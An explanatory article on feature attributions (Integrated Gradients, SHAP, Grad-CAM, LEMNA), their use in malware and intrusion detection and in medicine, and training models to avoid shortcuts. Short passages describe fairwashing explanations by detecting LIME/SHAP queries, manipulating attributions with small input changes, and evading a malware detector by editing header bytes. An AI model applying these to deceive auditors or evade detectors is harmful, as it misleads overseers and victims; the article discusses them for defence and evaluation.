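# Using feature attributions to improve a model's accuracy and robustness

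## What is a feature attribution?

A feature attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each part of a model's input contributed to one prediction. The parts, or features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a loan application. Researchers developed attributions to inspect models too complicated to interpret directly, such as neural networks, and inspection remains their main use. A smaller group of researchers feeds the scores back into the model to try to make it more accurate or harder to mislead.

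Suppose a hospital trains a network to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, but most of the sick patients in its archive came from a ward whose machine leaves a small marker in the corner of every image. The network learns to rely on the marker. It is nearly always right on new images from the same hospital, so its accuracy gives no reason for suspicion. An attribution for one of these images should give high scores to a few pixels in the corner and low scores to the lungs, and a radiologist who saw it would know at once that something was wrong.

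The marker is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the intended task. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway behind the car, and points out that nothing in ordinary training prevents this. Training rewards correct labels, and relying on the highway produces them as long as cars and highways appear together.

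### Input gradients and Integrated Gradients

Attribution methods treat the model as a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a single number, the score. In a regression model, the score is the predicted number. A classifier has one score for each class, so the user must choose which score to explain, usually the predicted class's. The attribution is a list, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, with one entry per feature.

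In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) explain the simplest method, the input gradient, by starting from a linear model. If $f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, the weight $w_i$ is how much the output rises when $x_i$ rises by one unit. A neural network has no fixed weights between input and output, but it has a slope at each point, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is the input gradient. A single backward pass computes it for all features. For images, researchers often take the absolute value at each pixel and draw the result as a heatmap, called a saliency map. Others multiply the gradient by the feature's value, since in a linear model a feature whose value is zero adds nothing to the output, however large its weight.

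A slope describes the function only near the input, so it can be misleading as an attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example that amounts to $f(x) = \min(1, x)$. The output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the input gradient is therefore 0 and $x$ receives no credit, even though $x$ is the only input and changing it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

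Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a path. The user first picks a reference input $x'$ that stands for "feature absent": a black image, say, or vectors of zeros in place of words. The method then moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, takes the input gradient at every point on the way, averages these gradients and multiplies the average for each feature by the distance that the feature has travelled:

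$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The function $f(x) = \min(1, x)$ has a slope of 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and a slope of 0 over the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$.

The agreement follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change between its two ends, for any number of features. The resulting property, called completeness, is that the attributions add up to the output minus a reference value. For Integrated Gradients, that value is the output at the reference input.

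$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes this as a complete accounting of the change in the output. Completeness means that each score has the same unit as the output. If a model sets an insurance premium 300 euros above the reference value and the driver's age has an attribution of 120, then age accounts for 120 of the 300 euros. The input gradient for age would instead be in euros per year. In the earlier example with $x$, the input gradient of 0 is the effect of changing $x$ slightly, while the attribution of 1 is the effect of $x$ being 2 rather than 0. This difference matters when training on attributions. An explanation loss is a term in the training objective that penalises attributions for departing from a target. If it used the input gradient, it would have nothing to correct at $x = 2$, even though the output there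 depends on $x$.

Practitioners cannot evaluate the integral exactly for a large network, so they approximate it by summing the gradients at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are enough in most cases, and they advise checking the sum against $f(x) - f(x')$ and adding points if the two do not match.

Completeness fixes the total but leaves open how the features share it, and the share depends on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2. From (1, 0) it gives $x_1$ nothing and $x_2$ the full 1, because only $x_2$ has changed along the way. Both lists are complete. The formula also has an awkward consequence for images: a pixel that equals its reference gets a score of exactly zero, whatever the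 network does with it. Had the hospital's marker been black, Integrated Gradients from a black image would have given its pixels no credit at all. (In regression the choice of reference value raises further questions of its own.)

### SHAP

A second family of attributions comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. Their method, SHAP, begins with no feature known, where the best available guess is the model's average prediction. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected prediction when its turn comes. Since that change usually depends on which features came earlier, SHAP averages it over every possible order. With $v(S)$ for the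 expected prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $N$ for the set of all $d$ features, the attribution is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. Every order starts at the average prediction and ends at the actual one, so SHAP values are complete, with the average prediction as the reference value. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. If such a model adds 3,000 euros to the predicted price of a house for each square metre, and a house has ten square metres more than the average, its floor area has an input gradient of 3,000 and a SHAP value of 30,000.

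Averaging over orders matters because a single order can treat features unfairly, even though its scores have the right sum. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) discusses Saabas values, an older method for decision trees that does not average over all orders. Its scores are complete, but they violate consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among complete attributions that assign zero to missing features, only Shapley values are consistent.

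The theorem does not define what it means for a feature to be unknown. One version of $v(S)$ fills in the missing features at random from the data, ignoring the known ones. The other fills them in with values that fit the known ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only when the features are independent, and the X-ray case shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose, to simplify, that the network uses only the marker, and that the marker and a shadow on the lung always occur together in the archive. Under the second version, knowing that the shadow is present implies that the marker is too, which raises the expected prediction. The shadow therefore receives half of the credit, though the network does not use it. The first version gives the shadow no credit, but it feeds the network images with a marker and no shadow. The network never met such images in training, and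 its output on them may be erratic. Researchers still disagree about which version to prefer.

SHAP also requires a lot of computation because the number of sets $S$ doubles with each additional feature. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. With more features, users sample some of the sets or use special algorithms, such as a fast, exact one for decision trees.

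SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when both use the same reference input and neither makes an error. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference. Along the straight path between them, $x_1$ is the smaller of the two, so the output changes only with $x_1$, and Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the whole change of 1. The Shapley calculation switches the features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time. The first switch leaves the minimum at 0 and the second raises it to 1, so averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/2. Integrated Gradients thus singles out the feature that limits the output along the path, while the Shapley calculation reflects that changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.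 A disagreement between two methods therefore need not reveal anything about the model, and Sarpong and Commey argue that it does so only to the extent that the methods share their reference, their path and their definition of an absent feature.

### Grad-CAM and the remaining methods

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that shows which regions of an image raised the score, without pixel-level detail. It applies to convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of feature maps. Each feature map is a grid of numbers that shows where in the image some pattern occurs. The last of these layers represents complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still preserves the layout of the image.

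The calculation takes the score $y^c$ of the class in question and computes its gradient with respect to every cell of every map $A^k$ in this last layer. It averages the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map, which gives one weight per map, and then adds up the maps in proportion to their weights:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

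The maximum sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this because regions with negative values probably belong to other classes. For example, in a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should leave out the dog. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. This grid would be fine enough to locate a marker in the corner of an X-ray, but not to trace its outline. Grad-CAM is not complete in the sense above, and because it discards negative values, it cannot show that a region counted against the prediction.

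Two other common approaches are relevance propagation and occlusion. Relevance propagation passes the output score backwards from layer to layer, dividing it at each step among the units that produced it. Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and records how far the score drops.

### Plausibility and fidelity

People judge attributions by their plausibility and fidelity, which are easy to confuse. Plausibility is agreement with a human rationale, an annotation of the evidence the model ought to use, such as an outline of the lungs or a highlighted phrase. Fidelity, which many authors call "faithfulness", is agreement with what the model's output actually depends on. Nielsen and colleagues describe a high-fidelity method as one that gives high scores to features whose removal greatly harms the network's performance.

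The heatmap with its bright spot in the corner has fidelity but no plausibility, and it is useful because it exposes a fault in the network. A map with plausibility but no fidelity is more dangerous. If a method simply traced the lungs in every X-ray, whatever network it was meant to explain, radiologists would find its maps convincing, the maps would closely match their own annotations, and nobody would notice the marker. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar case, in which researchers replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers. Guided backpropagation, a popular modification of the input gradient, still produced much the same pictures. A map that hardly changes when the learned weights are replaced cannot be good evidence of what the network learned.

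Plausibility is easy to measure where annotations exist, by calculating how much of the attribution falls inside the annotated region. Fidelity is harder to measure because nobody has the correct attribution to compare with. One test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures the change in the model's output, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that the output score may fall merely because the damaged image is unlike the training images. For text models, Sarpong and Commey recommend a cleaner test that uses a deliberately planted shortcut. The experimenter inserts a particular word into the training examples of one class, verifies that the model has come to depend on it, and checks whether the attribution ranks that word near the top.

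Fel (2024) observes in *Sparks of Explainability* that heatmaps show which regions of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. This limit applies even to a perfectly faithful attribution. The lungs could score highly because the network responds to signs of disease, or equally because it responds to the grain of a particular scanner's images. An attribution can show that the network isn't relying on the corner of the image, but not that it reads the lungs as a doctor would.

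### What "better" can mean

Claims that attributions make a model better may refer to any of three things, and success in one does not guarantee success in another.

The most familiar is accuracy on in-distribution data, meaning new examples drawn in the same way as the training data, such as next month's X-rays from the same hospital. The marker predicts the label in these images, so a network that stopped using it might well become less accurate.

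Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data drawn under changed conditions, such as at a second hospital whose machines leave no marker or leave it on every image. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that a model that relies on a shortcut can do arbitrarily badly on such data, because its accuracy depends on how well the shortcut predicts the label there. To detect this reliance, testers change the backgrounds of images, delete the foreground object, or combine the object of one class with the background of another. One would expect an attribution that exposes the marker to be most useful on out-of-distribution data.

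The remaining sense of robustness is resistance to adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model err. Nielsen and colleagues mean changes that are too small for a person to notice but still change the model's decision. An attacker looks for the change that does the most damage, whereas the second hospital does not choose its images to make the network fail. A network could therefore ignore the marker and perform well at both hospitals, yet still mistake a healthy chest for a sick one after a faint change to thousands of pixels.

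## How have explanations been used in security and safety-critical systems?

The literature on explanation often uses "security-relevant" for both computer security and safety-critical systems, though the two raise different problems. Computer security is the defence of computers and networks against attackers. Machine learning is used there to detect malicious software (malware) and network intrusions, and to search code for vulnerabilities. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, whether or not anyone attacks it. The usual examples come from medicine, aviation and driving. Some systems belong to both groups. In the review *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) describe a detector that watches a patient's remote-monitoring device for signs of an attack and sends its findings to medical staff for confirmation.

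Explanations in security are mostly for analysts, who receive far more alerts each day than they can investigate. A good explanation lets an analyst dismiss a false alarm quickly or check a verdict before acting on it. Developers can use the same explanation to find errors in the detector, and attackers can use it to evade the detector. In safety-critical work, the typical reader is a doctor or pilot deciding whether to rely on one output, or a regulator deciding whether to allow the system.

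### From DREBIN to LEMNA

An early example in security is DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps that Arp and colleagues presented in 2014. DREBIN extracts features from an app without running it, such as the permissions the app requests and the network addresses in its code. The detector is a linear model, so it adds up the weights of the features that are present and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose permission to send text messages has a weight of 1.2, access to the phone's identity 0.7 and use of the touchscreen −0.4, and the threshold is 1. An app with all three features scores 1.5, and the first two weights explain the alarm.

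Because DREBIN's weights already amount to an attribution, it can list the features that contributed most to each classification with almost no extra computation. Nadeem and colleagues group it with systems that give phone users a warning and the reason for it. The list therefore serves mainly to justify alerts, although an expert could also use it to check them.

Neural networks later replaced linear models in many detectors, and with them this convenience disappeared. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, designed an explanation method specifically for such networks. LEMNA builds on an older method, LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input by switching off features at random, records the network's output for each copy, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients of that linear model are the attribution. A single linear model fits badly where the network's output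 bends sharply near the input, so LEMNA fits a weighted mixture of $K$ linear models:

$$g(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,(\beta_k \cdot x + \epsilon_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of the $k$-th model, $\beta_k$ is its list of coefficients and $\epsilon_k$ is random noise. LEMNA also adds a penalty that pushes the coefficients of neighbouring features towards each other. This suits program code, where neighbouring bytes or instructions usually work together.

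Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a malware classifier and on a network that finds where functions begin in a compiled program. They reported that its explanations had much higher fidelity than those of existing methods. They also used the explanations to check how the networks behaved, trace the causes of misclassifications and patch those errors automatically. To patch an error, they identified the few features behind it and retrained the network on additional examples in which those features took other values. LEMNA was meant for developers, unlike DREBIN, whose lists were for the person who received a warning. LEMNA's patches are an early case of attributions being used to change the model they explain.

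### Comparing the methods on four detectors

By 2019 developers had many explanation methods to choose from but little evidence about which worked on security data. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, rebuilt four published detectors and used them to compare six explanation methods. Drebin+ is a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 document features. DAMD reads the raw instructions of Android apps, and VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in short pieces of C and C++ code. The rebuilt detectors' accuracies ranged from 90.8% (VulDeePecker) to 99.4% (Mimicus+).

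One test measured fidelity by deleting the highest-scoring features one after another and plotting the detector's score for its original class. The area under this curve is smaller when the score falls faster. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that deletion tests create inputs unlike the training data, but this is less of a concern for Drebin+, where removing a feature only means marking it absent, as most features are in any app. Another test ran each method three times on the same input and measured how many of the top features the runs had in common.

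| Method | Area under deletion curve (lower is better) | Overlap of top features between runs (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| Input gradient | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 |

These figures are averages over the four detectors. The three methods with perfect overlap compute their scores from the network's internals, without randomness. LIME, LEMNA and the version of SHAP in this comparison randomly alter the input, and two runs on the same file shared fewer than half of their top features on every detector. On DAMD, whose inputs can have hundreds of thousands of features, the two runs shared almost none. LEMNA also took about an hour to explain the largest app.

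Random alteration has a further weakness on security data. A few features are enough to make an app look malicious, while looking harmless depends on a great many. Switching off features at random therefore often changes a verdict from malicious to benign, but almost never the reverse. For a benign app, nearly all the altered copies get the same verdict as the original, so the linear model has almost no differences to learn from. Warnecke and colleagues show a benign app for which SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. They estimate that about two thirds of the Drebin+ samples had too few altered copies of the opposite class for a usable explanation.

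Explanation methods can give plausible answers that point an analyst to different parts of the same code. The vulnerability detector VulDeePecker correctly flagged a program that copies 100 characters into a buffer that holds 50. Integrated Gradients highlighted the instruction that fills the source text with characters, while LIME highlighted the instruction that copies the text and marked the filling instruction as evidence against a vulnerability.

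*SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) found much the same when it tested nine methods on system logs, malware and adversarial images. The methods differed widely in which features they marked as important, and those that work backwards through the network again found relevant features more reliably than those that alter the input. Bhusal and colleagues also interviewed security experts, who found the explanations hard to use and often at odds with their own knowledge. An explanation that experts find strange may be unfaithful, or it may faithfully describe a flawed detector, and an analyst may be unable to tell which.

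### Flaws that explanations exposed

Warnecke and colleagues then read the explanations as a security analyst would. Mimicus+ classified 99.4% of the PDF files correctly, and its most important feature was the number of JavaScript elements in the file. This cue is reasonable, since 88% of the malicious files in the data contained JavaScript and only about 6% of the harmless ones did. But it is fragile, because an attacker could avoid JavaScript or disguise it. Other high-scoring features, such as the number of boxes in US letter size, had no apparent connection to security.

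The other detectors gave mixed results. Drebin+ classified several apps as harmless because they used the touchscreen, could be started from the menu and had permission to access the internet, although malicious apps often have these features too. Its malware classifications made more sense because they depended on features such as permission to send text messages, which one common family of malware uses to run up charges on premium numbers. VulDeePecker gave high scores to semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which suggests that it had memorised peculiarities of its training data. It also cut each piece of code off after 50 tokens (words or symbols), so it sometimes never received the part an expert would want to examine.

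Warnecke and colleagues claim to have found such artefacts in all four detectors, but the DAMD result they describe is a success. In every sample of a malware family called GoldDream, the highest-scoring instructions came from the part of the program that intercepts text messages and phone calls. For the other three detectors, they recommend steps such as cleaning the training data, but they did not retrain the detectors to test whether this would help. Their study is therefore evidence that explanations can reveal flaws, but it does not show how much fixing them would improve accuracy.

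In a more detailed demonstration, Nadeem and colleagues trained a model to recognise traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, using a public dataset with about 65 million harmless connections and 1.5 million malicious ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 86.4%. They then applied SHAP, LIME and LEMNA to 100 connections that the model had classified correctly and 40 that it had misclassified. According to SHAP, the model relied heavily on a connection's start time and on its source and destination ports, the numbers that identify the programs at either end.

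The start time is a clear example of a shortcut. The dataset records it as a running count of seconds, so every future connection will have a higher value than any in the training data. The malicious traffic came from machines that researchers had deliberately infected, and the model could do well by learning when those machines had been running the malware. The source port is also a poor basis for classifying traffic, since the computer that opens a connection usually picks the number more or less arbitrarily. A small decision tree trained on the same data reached 83.6% and used the same two features near the top, which confirms that the shortcut was present in the data. Anyone could see this by reading the tree, without an attribution method.

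Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) used a tree for a related purpose in *AI/ML for Network Security*. Their tool, Trustee, trains a decision tree to imitate a finished model closely, so that an expert can read the tree in place of the model. They applied it to published network-security models with excellent reported results and found that several depended on shortcuts or would fail on traffic unlike their training data. Trustee explains the model as a whole and gives no scores for a single input, so it is not a feature attribution method. It exposes the same kind of fault, however, and it does so without requiring an analyst to generalise from a few dozen individual explanations. (Clustering the attributions of many inputs is another way around that problem.)

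Developers have sometimes used explanations to fix models as well as diagnose them. Nadeem and colleagues report that one group used SHAP to find the words that wrongly activated a voice assistant, then devised countermeasures. Another group looked for the smallest changes to misclassified network events that would have made an intrusion detector classify them correctly, and expected these changes to guide improvements. Nadeem and colleagues object that these events came from the test set. If developers adjust a detector to correct its errors on particular test data, its score on those data will rise whether or not it has become better at detecting new intrusions.

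Attackers can use the same information. In another case from the review, researchers applied Integrated Gradients to a malware detector to learn which fields of a program file it relied on. They could then evade detection by changing a few bytes in the file's header. This finding would have been useful to a defender too, because a malware detector shouldn't rely on header bytes that an attacker can change freely.

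### Medicine, aviation and driving

In safety-critical work, explanations are usually meant to help a person decide whether to rely on an output. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, give the examples of an autonomous vehicle that meets an obstacle and a medical system that helps to determine a patient's treatment. In the medical case, the physician, the patient and the developer each need a different explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a heatmap that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. If the radiologist has already seen the lesion, the heatmap adds little. It does not give the patient's risk factors or indicate what to do next.

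European law requires some form of explanation in such settings but does not specify the method. Pachl and colleagues read the General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. They also cite the EU AI Act, which requires transparency and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13 of the Act, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisation that uses it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The article does not require feature attributions, and a provider could try to meet it with clear instructions and documented error rates.

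The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Aircraft and road vehicles are mostly outside these duties because the Act leaves them to the rules of their own sectors.

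The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Pilots and air traffic controllers need understandable, relevant explanations during operation, early enough to use. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need explanations before or after operation, to establish how a system came to behave as it did. An attribution that takes an hour to compute would be useless in a cockpit but acceptable in an investigation. Only the second kind is likely to lead to changes in the model, since a pilot in flight can do no more than accept or reject its output.

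### Have explanations mostly served to justify decisions?

Researchers who train models on attributions often say that explanations have mostly been used to justify decisions and that their use for improving models is neglected. The same claim appears in a study of turbomachinery. Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2022) reviewed methods for improving models with explanations in *Beyond Explaining*. In their judgement as specialists, which is not based on a count, explanation tools are "seldomly used beyond visualization purposes" and researchers had only recently begun to improve models with them.

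Nadeem and colleagues selected 75 security studies from more than 300. Of the studies they reviewed, 58% used explanations to help the people who operate a model. Only 22.3% helped the people who design it, and this share includes work on whether the explanations are reliable. The percentages are rough because Nadeem and colleagues chose studies to represent each problem area, but the gap is wide. Not all of the systems that help operators do so by justifying a decision. Some sort alerts by urgency, and one suggests patches for vulnerable code. Only 14% of the studies tested explanations on users, with a median of eight participants.

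The most recent figures come from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who examined 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. A language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% included a study with users, and 76% demonstrated or discussed a concrete practical effect. The last figure is weak evidence against the complaint that explanations go unused, because it includes papers that only discuss an effect. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls that few submissions to a 2023 workshop he co-organised on practical applications described any. He writes that authors commonly justified their methods by citing high-stakes uses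 or users' trust, but that real demonstrations were rare.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and the answers fit the claim less well. Twenty said they had wanted to increase trust, but 18 had wanted to debug a model. Only three mentioned compliance with regulations. About three quarters said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, though the sample is small and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. Thirteen reported difficulty fitting explanations into their work, and 15 did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good.

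Research on using explanations to improve models has also grown and is no longer obscure. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) cites several earlier surveys of the subject, including one on language models and one on removing shortcuts. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) claims that attribution has already shifted from inspecting decisions to improving and controlling models. It cites a handful of recent papers, including one that corrects shortcuts in image classifiers, which show that such work exists but not that it predominates.

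The claim is therefore correct in a narrow form. Many people look at explanations while debugging a model, and did so before 2022, but far fewer have fed the explanations back into training or measured whether the model improved. Debugging by eye is hard to evaluate because the changes depend on the developer's judgement, and another developer might have made different changes after seeing the same heatmap.

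### Can a convincing explanation protect a brittle model?

A serious objection to using explanations as justification is that a plausible attribution makes people more willing to accept a model, whether or not the model deserves it. Nadeem and colleagues discuss "fairwashing", in which a company extracts fair-looking explanations from a model it knows to be unfair. One way to do this exploits methods such as LIME and SHAP, which query the model with artificially altered inputs that a second model can distinguish from real ones. A dishonest lender could use its discriminatory model for real applicants and a harmless one for the artificial queries, so that the explanation would describe the harmless model.

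An outsider can also manipulate an explanation by altering the input. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that moves the attribution $\phi$ towards a chosen target $t$ but leaves the prediction almost as it was:

$$\min_{\delta}\; d_e\big(\phi(x+\delta),\, t\big) + \gamma\, d_p\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

The first term measures the distance between the new attribution and the target, the second measures the change in the prediction, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Pachl and colleagues describe how such an attack could lead a radiologist to take a biopsy from the wrong place, because the highlighted region of the scan moves while the system's diagnosis stays the same. With a different objective, an attacker can change the prediction and keep the attribution, so that malware is classified as harmless with a reassuring explanation.

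Such attacks are harder in security than in image recognition. Warnecke and colleagues note that attackers need access to the model or to the process that produces the explanations. Many security features are also either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change them imperceptibly, and a careless change to a program may stop it from working. These obstacles hinder outside attackers, but they don't prevent a company from manipulating its own explanations or unknowingly using an unfaithful attribution method.

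Nadeem and colleagues recommend using models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees, or otherwise proving that the explanation and the model are equivalent. Their example suggests that choosing a readable model can sacrifice little performance, since the tree was less than three percentage points behind the black-box model. For images or long programs, there may be no readable model of comparable accuracy, and proofs of equivalence are still uncommon in security.

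Another reply accepts the objection to using attributions for justifying a detector, but not for finding its faults. If an attribution makes a detector look reasonable, the analyst has learned little, because a misleading attribution could look just as reasonable. But if an attribution gives a high score to the start time of a connection, the developer can remove the start time, retrain the detector and compare the two versions on traffic from a later month. If the attribution was wrong, the comparison will show no benefit, and the developer will have wasted one round of training.

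## How can a model be trained on its own attributions?

A developer who finds that a network traffic model relies on a connection's start time can delete that column and retrain. Many shortcuts are harder to delete. For example, the highway behind a car fills different pixels in every photograph, and cutting it out of thousands of images would leave holes whose shape might reveal the label. The developer can instead leave the images unchanged and penalise the model during training for relying on the wrong part of them.

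### The joint objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise a prediction loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Training on attributions adds an explanation loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{expl}}\big(\phi_\theta(x),\, e\big)$$

Here $\phi_\theta(x)$ is the attribution for the model's current prediction, and $e$ is the target attribution, such as zero on every highway pixel. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction loss can increase in exchange for a lower explanation loss. Training with $\lambda = 0$ produces the unguided model.

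At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the predictions and their attributions, and changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted sum. It recomputes the attributions each time because they change with the model. After training, the model needs neither attributions nor targets and handles new inputs at the usual speed.

*Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) surveys this approach under the name explanation-guided learning. Its version of the objective has a third term for properties that any good attribution should have, such as high scores on only a few features. That term has no target, so it needs no annotated data.

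### An example with two features

A very small model shows what the penalty does. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. A true feature $x_1$ agrees with the label in 85% of examples and a shortcut $x_2$ agrees in 95%, independently of each other once the label is given. Both features are also +1 or −1. The model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts the sign. In a linear model the input gradients are the weights, so penalising the shortcut's squared attribution means penalising $w_2^2$:

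$$\min_{w_1, w_2}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(y - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)^2\big] + \lambda w_2^2$$

The average of $x_1y$ is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, the average of $x_2y$ is 0.9, and the average of $x_1x_2$ is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations,

$$w_1 + 0.63\,w_2 = 0.7, \qquad 0.63\,w_1 + (1+\lambda)\,w_2 = 0.9,$$

whose solution is

$$w_1 = \frac{0.133 + 0.7\lambda}{0.603 + \lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{0.459}{0.603 + \lambda}.$$

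Without a penalty, the true feature has a weight of 0.22 and the shortcut has a weight of 0.76. When the two features disagree, the larger weight determines the sign of the output, so the model always follows the shortcut. Its accuracy is 95% in training and falls to 50% once the shortcut becomes random, although the true feature is still right 85% of the time. The true feature gets the larger weight when 0.133 + 0.7λ exceeds 0.459, which happens at a λ of about 0.47.

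| λ | Weight of true feature | Weight of shortcut | Accuracy, shortcut as in training | Accuracy, shortcut random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 85% | 85% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 85% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 85% | 85% |

At λ = 0.4, the shortcut's attribution has fallen by 40% but no predictions have changed, so an attribution can look much better while the model behaves as before. The table also shows that the corrected model is ten points less accurate on data like the training data, because the shortcut still works there.

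### Penalising input gradients

People used human rationales to train models before neural networks dominated the field. Zaidan and colleagues did so in 2007 for classifiers of film reviews. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied the idea to the attributions of neural networks. An annotator supplies a matrix $A$ in which $A_{nd} = 1$ if feature $d$ should be irrelevant to example $n$, and 0 otherwise. With $\hat{y}_{nk}$ for the predicted probability of class $k$, the objective is

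$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual loss for classifiers, and the last is a standard penalty on large parameters. The middle term sums the squared input gradients of all features marked irrelevant. An example without annotations contributes nothing to it. If $A$ is 1 everywhere, the term discourages sensitivity to any input. Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that this can help a network generalise.

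Ross and colleagues take the gradient of log probabilities because it performed best. The likely reason is that penalizing the gradient of the probabilities themselves would have little effect on a confident network. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ equals $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the score from which the model computes $p$. For the summed log probabilities, the factor is $1 - 2p$. As the model becomes certain, the first factor approaches 0, while the size of the second approaches 1.

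The clearest experiment by Ross and colleagues used tiny images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. Two rules separated the classes equally well: whether the four corners had the same colour, and whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Networks trained on labels alone learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the top-row rule, and at intermediate settings it used a mixture of the two. The switch required annotations for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every batch included some annotated images.

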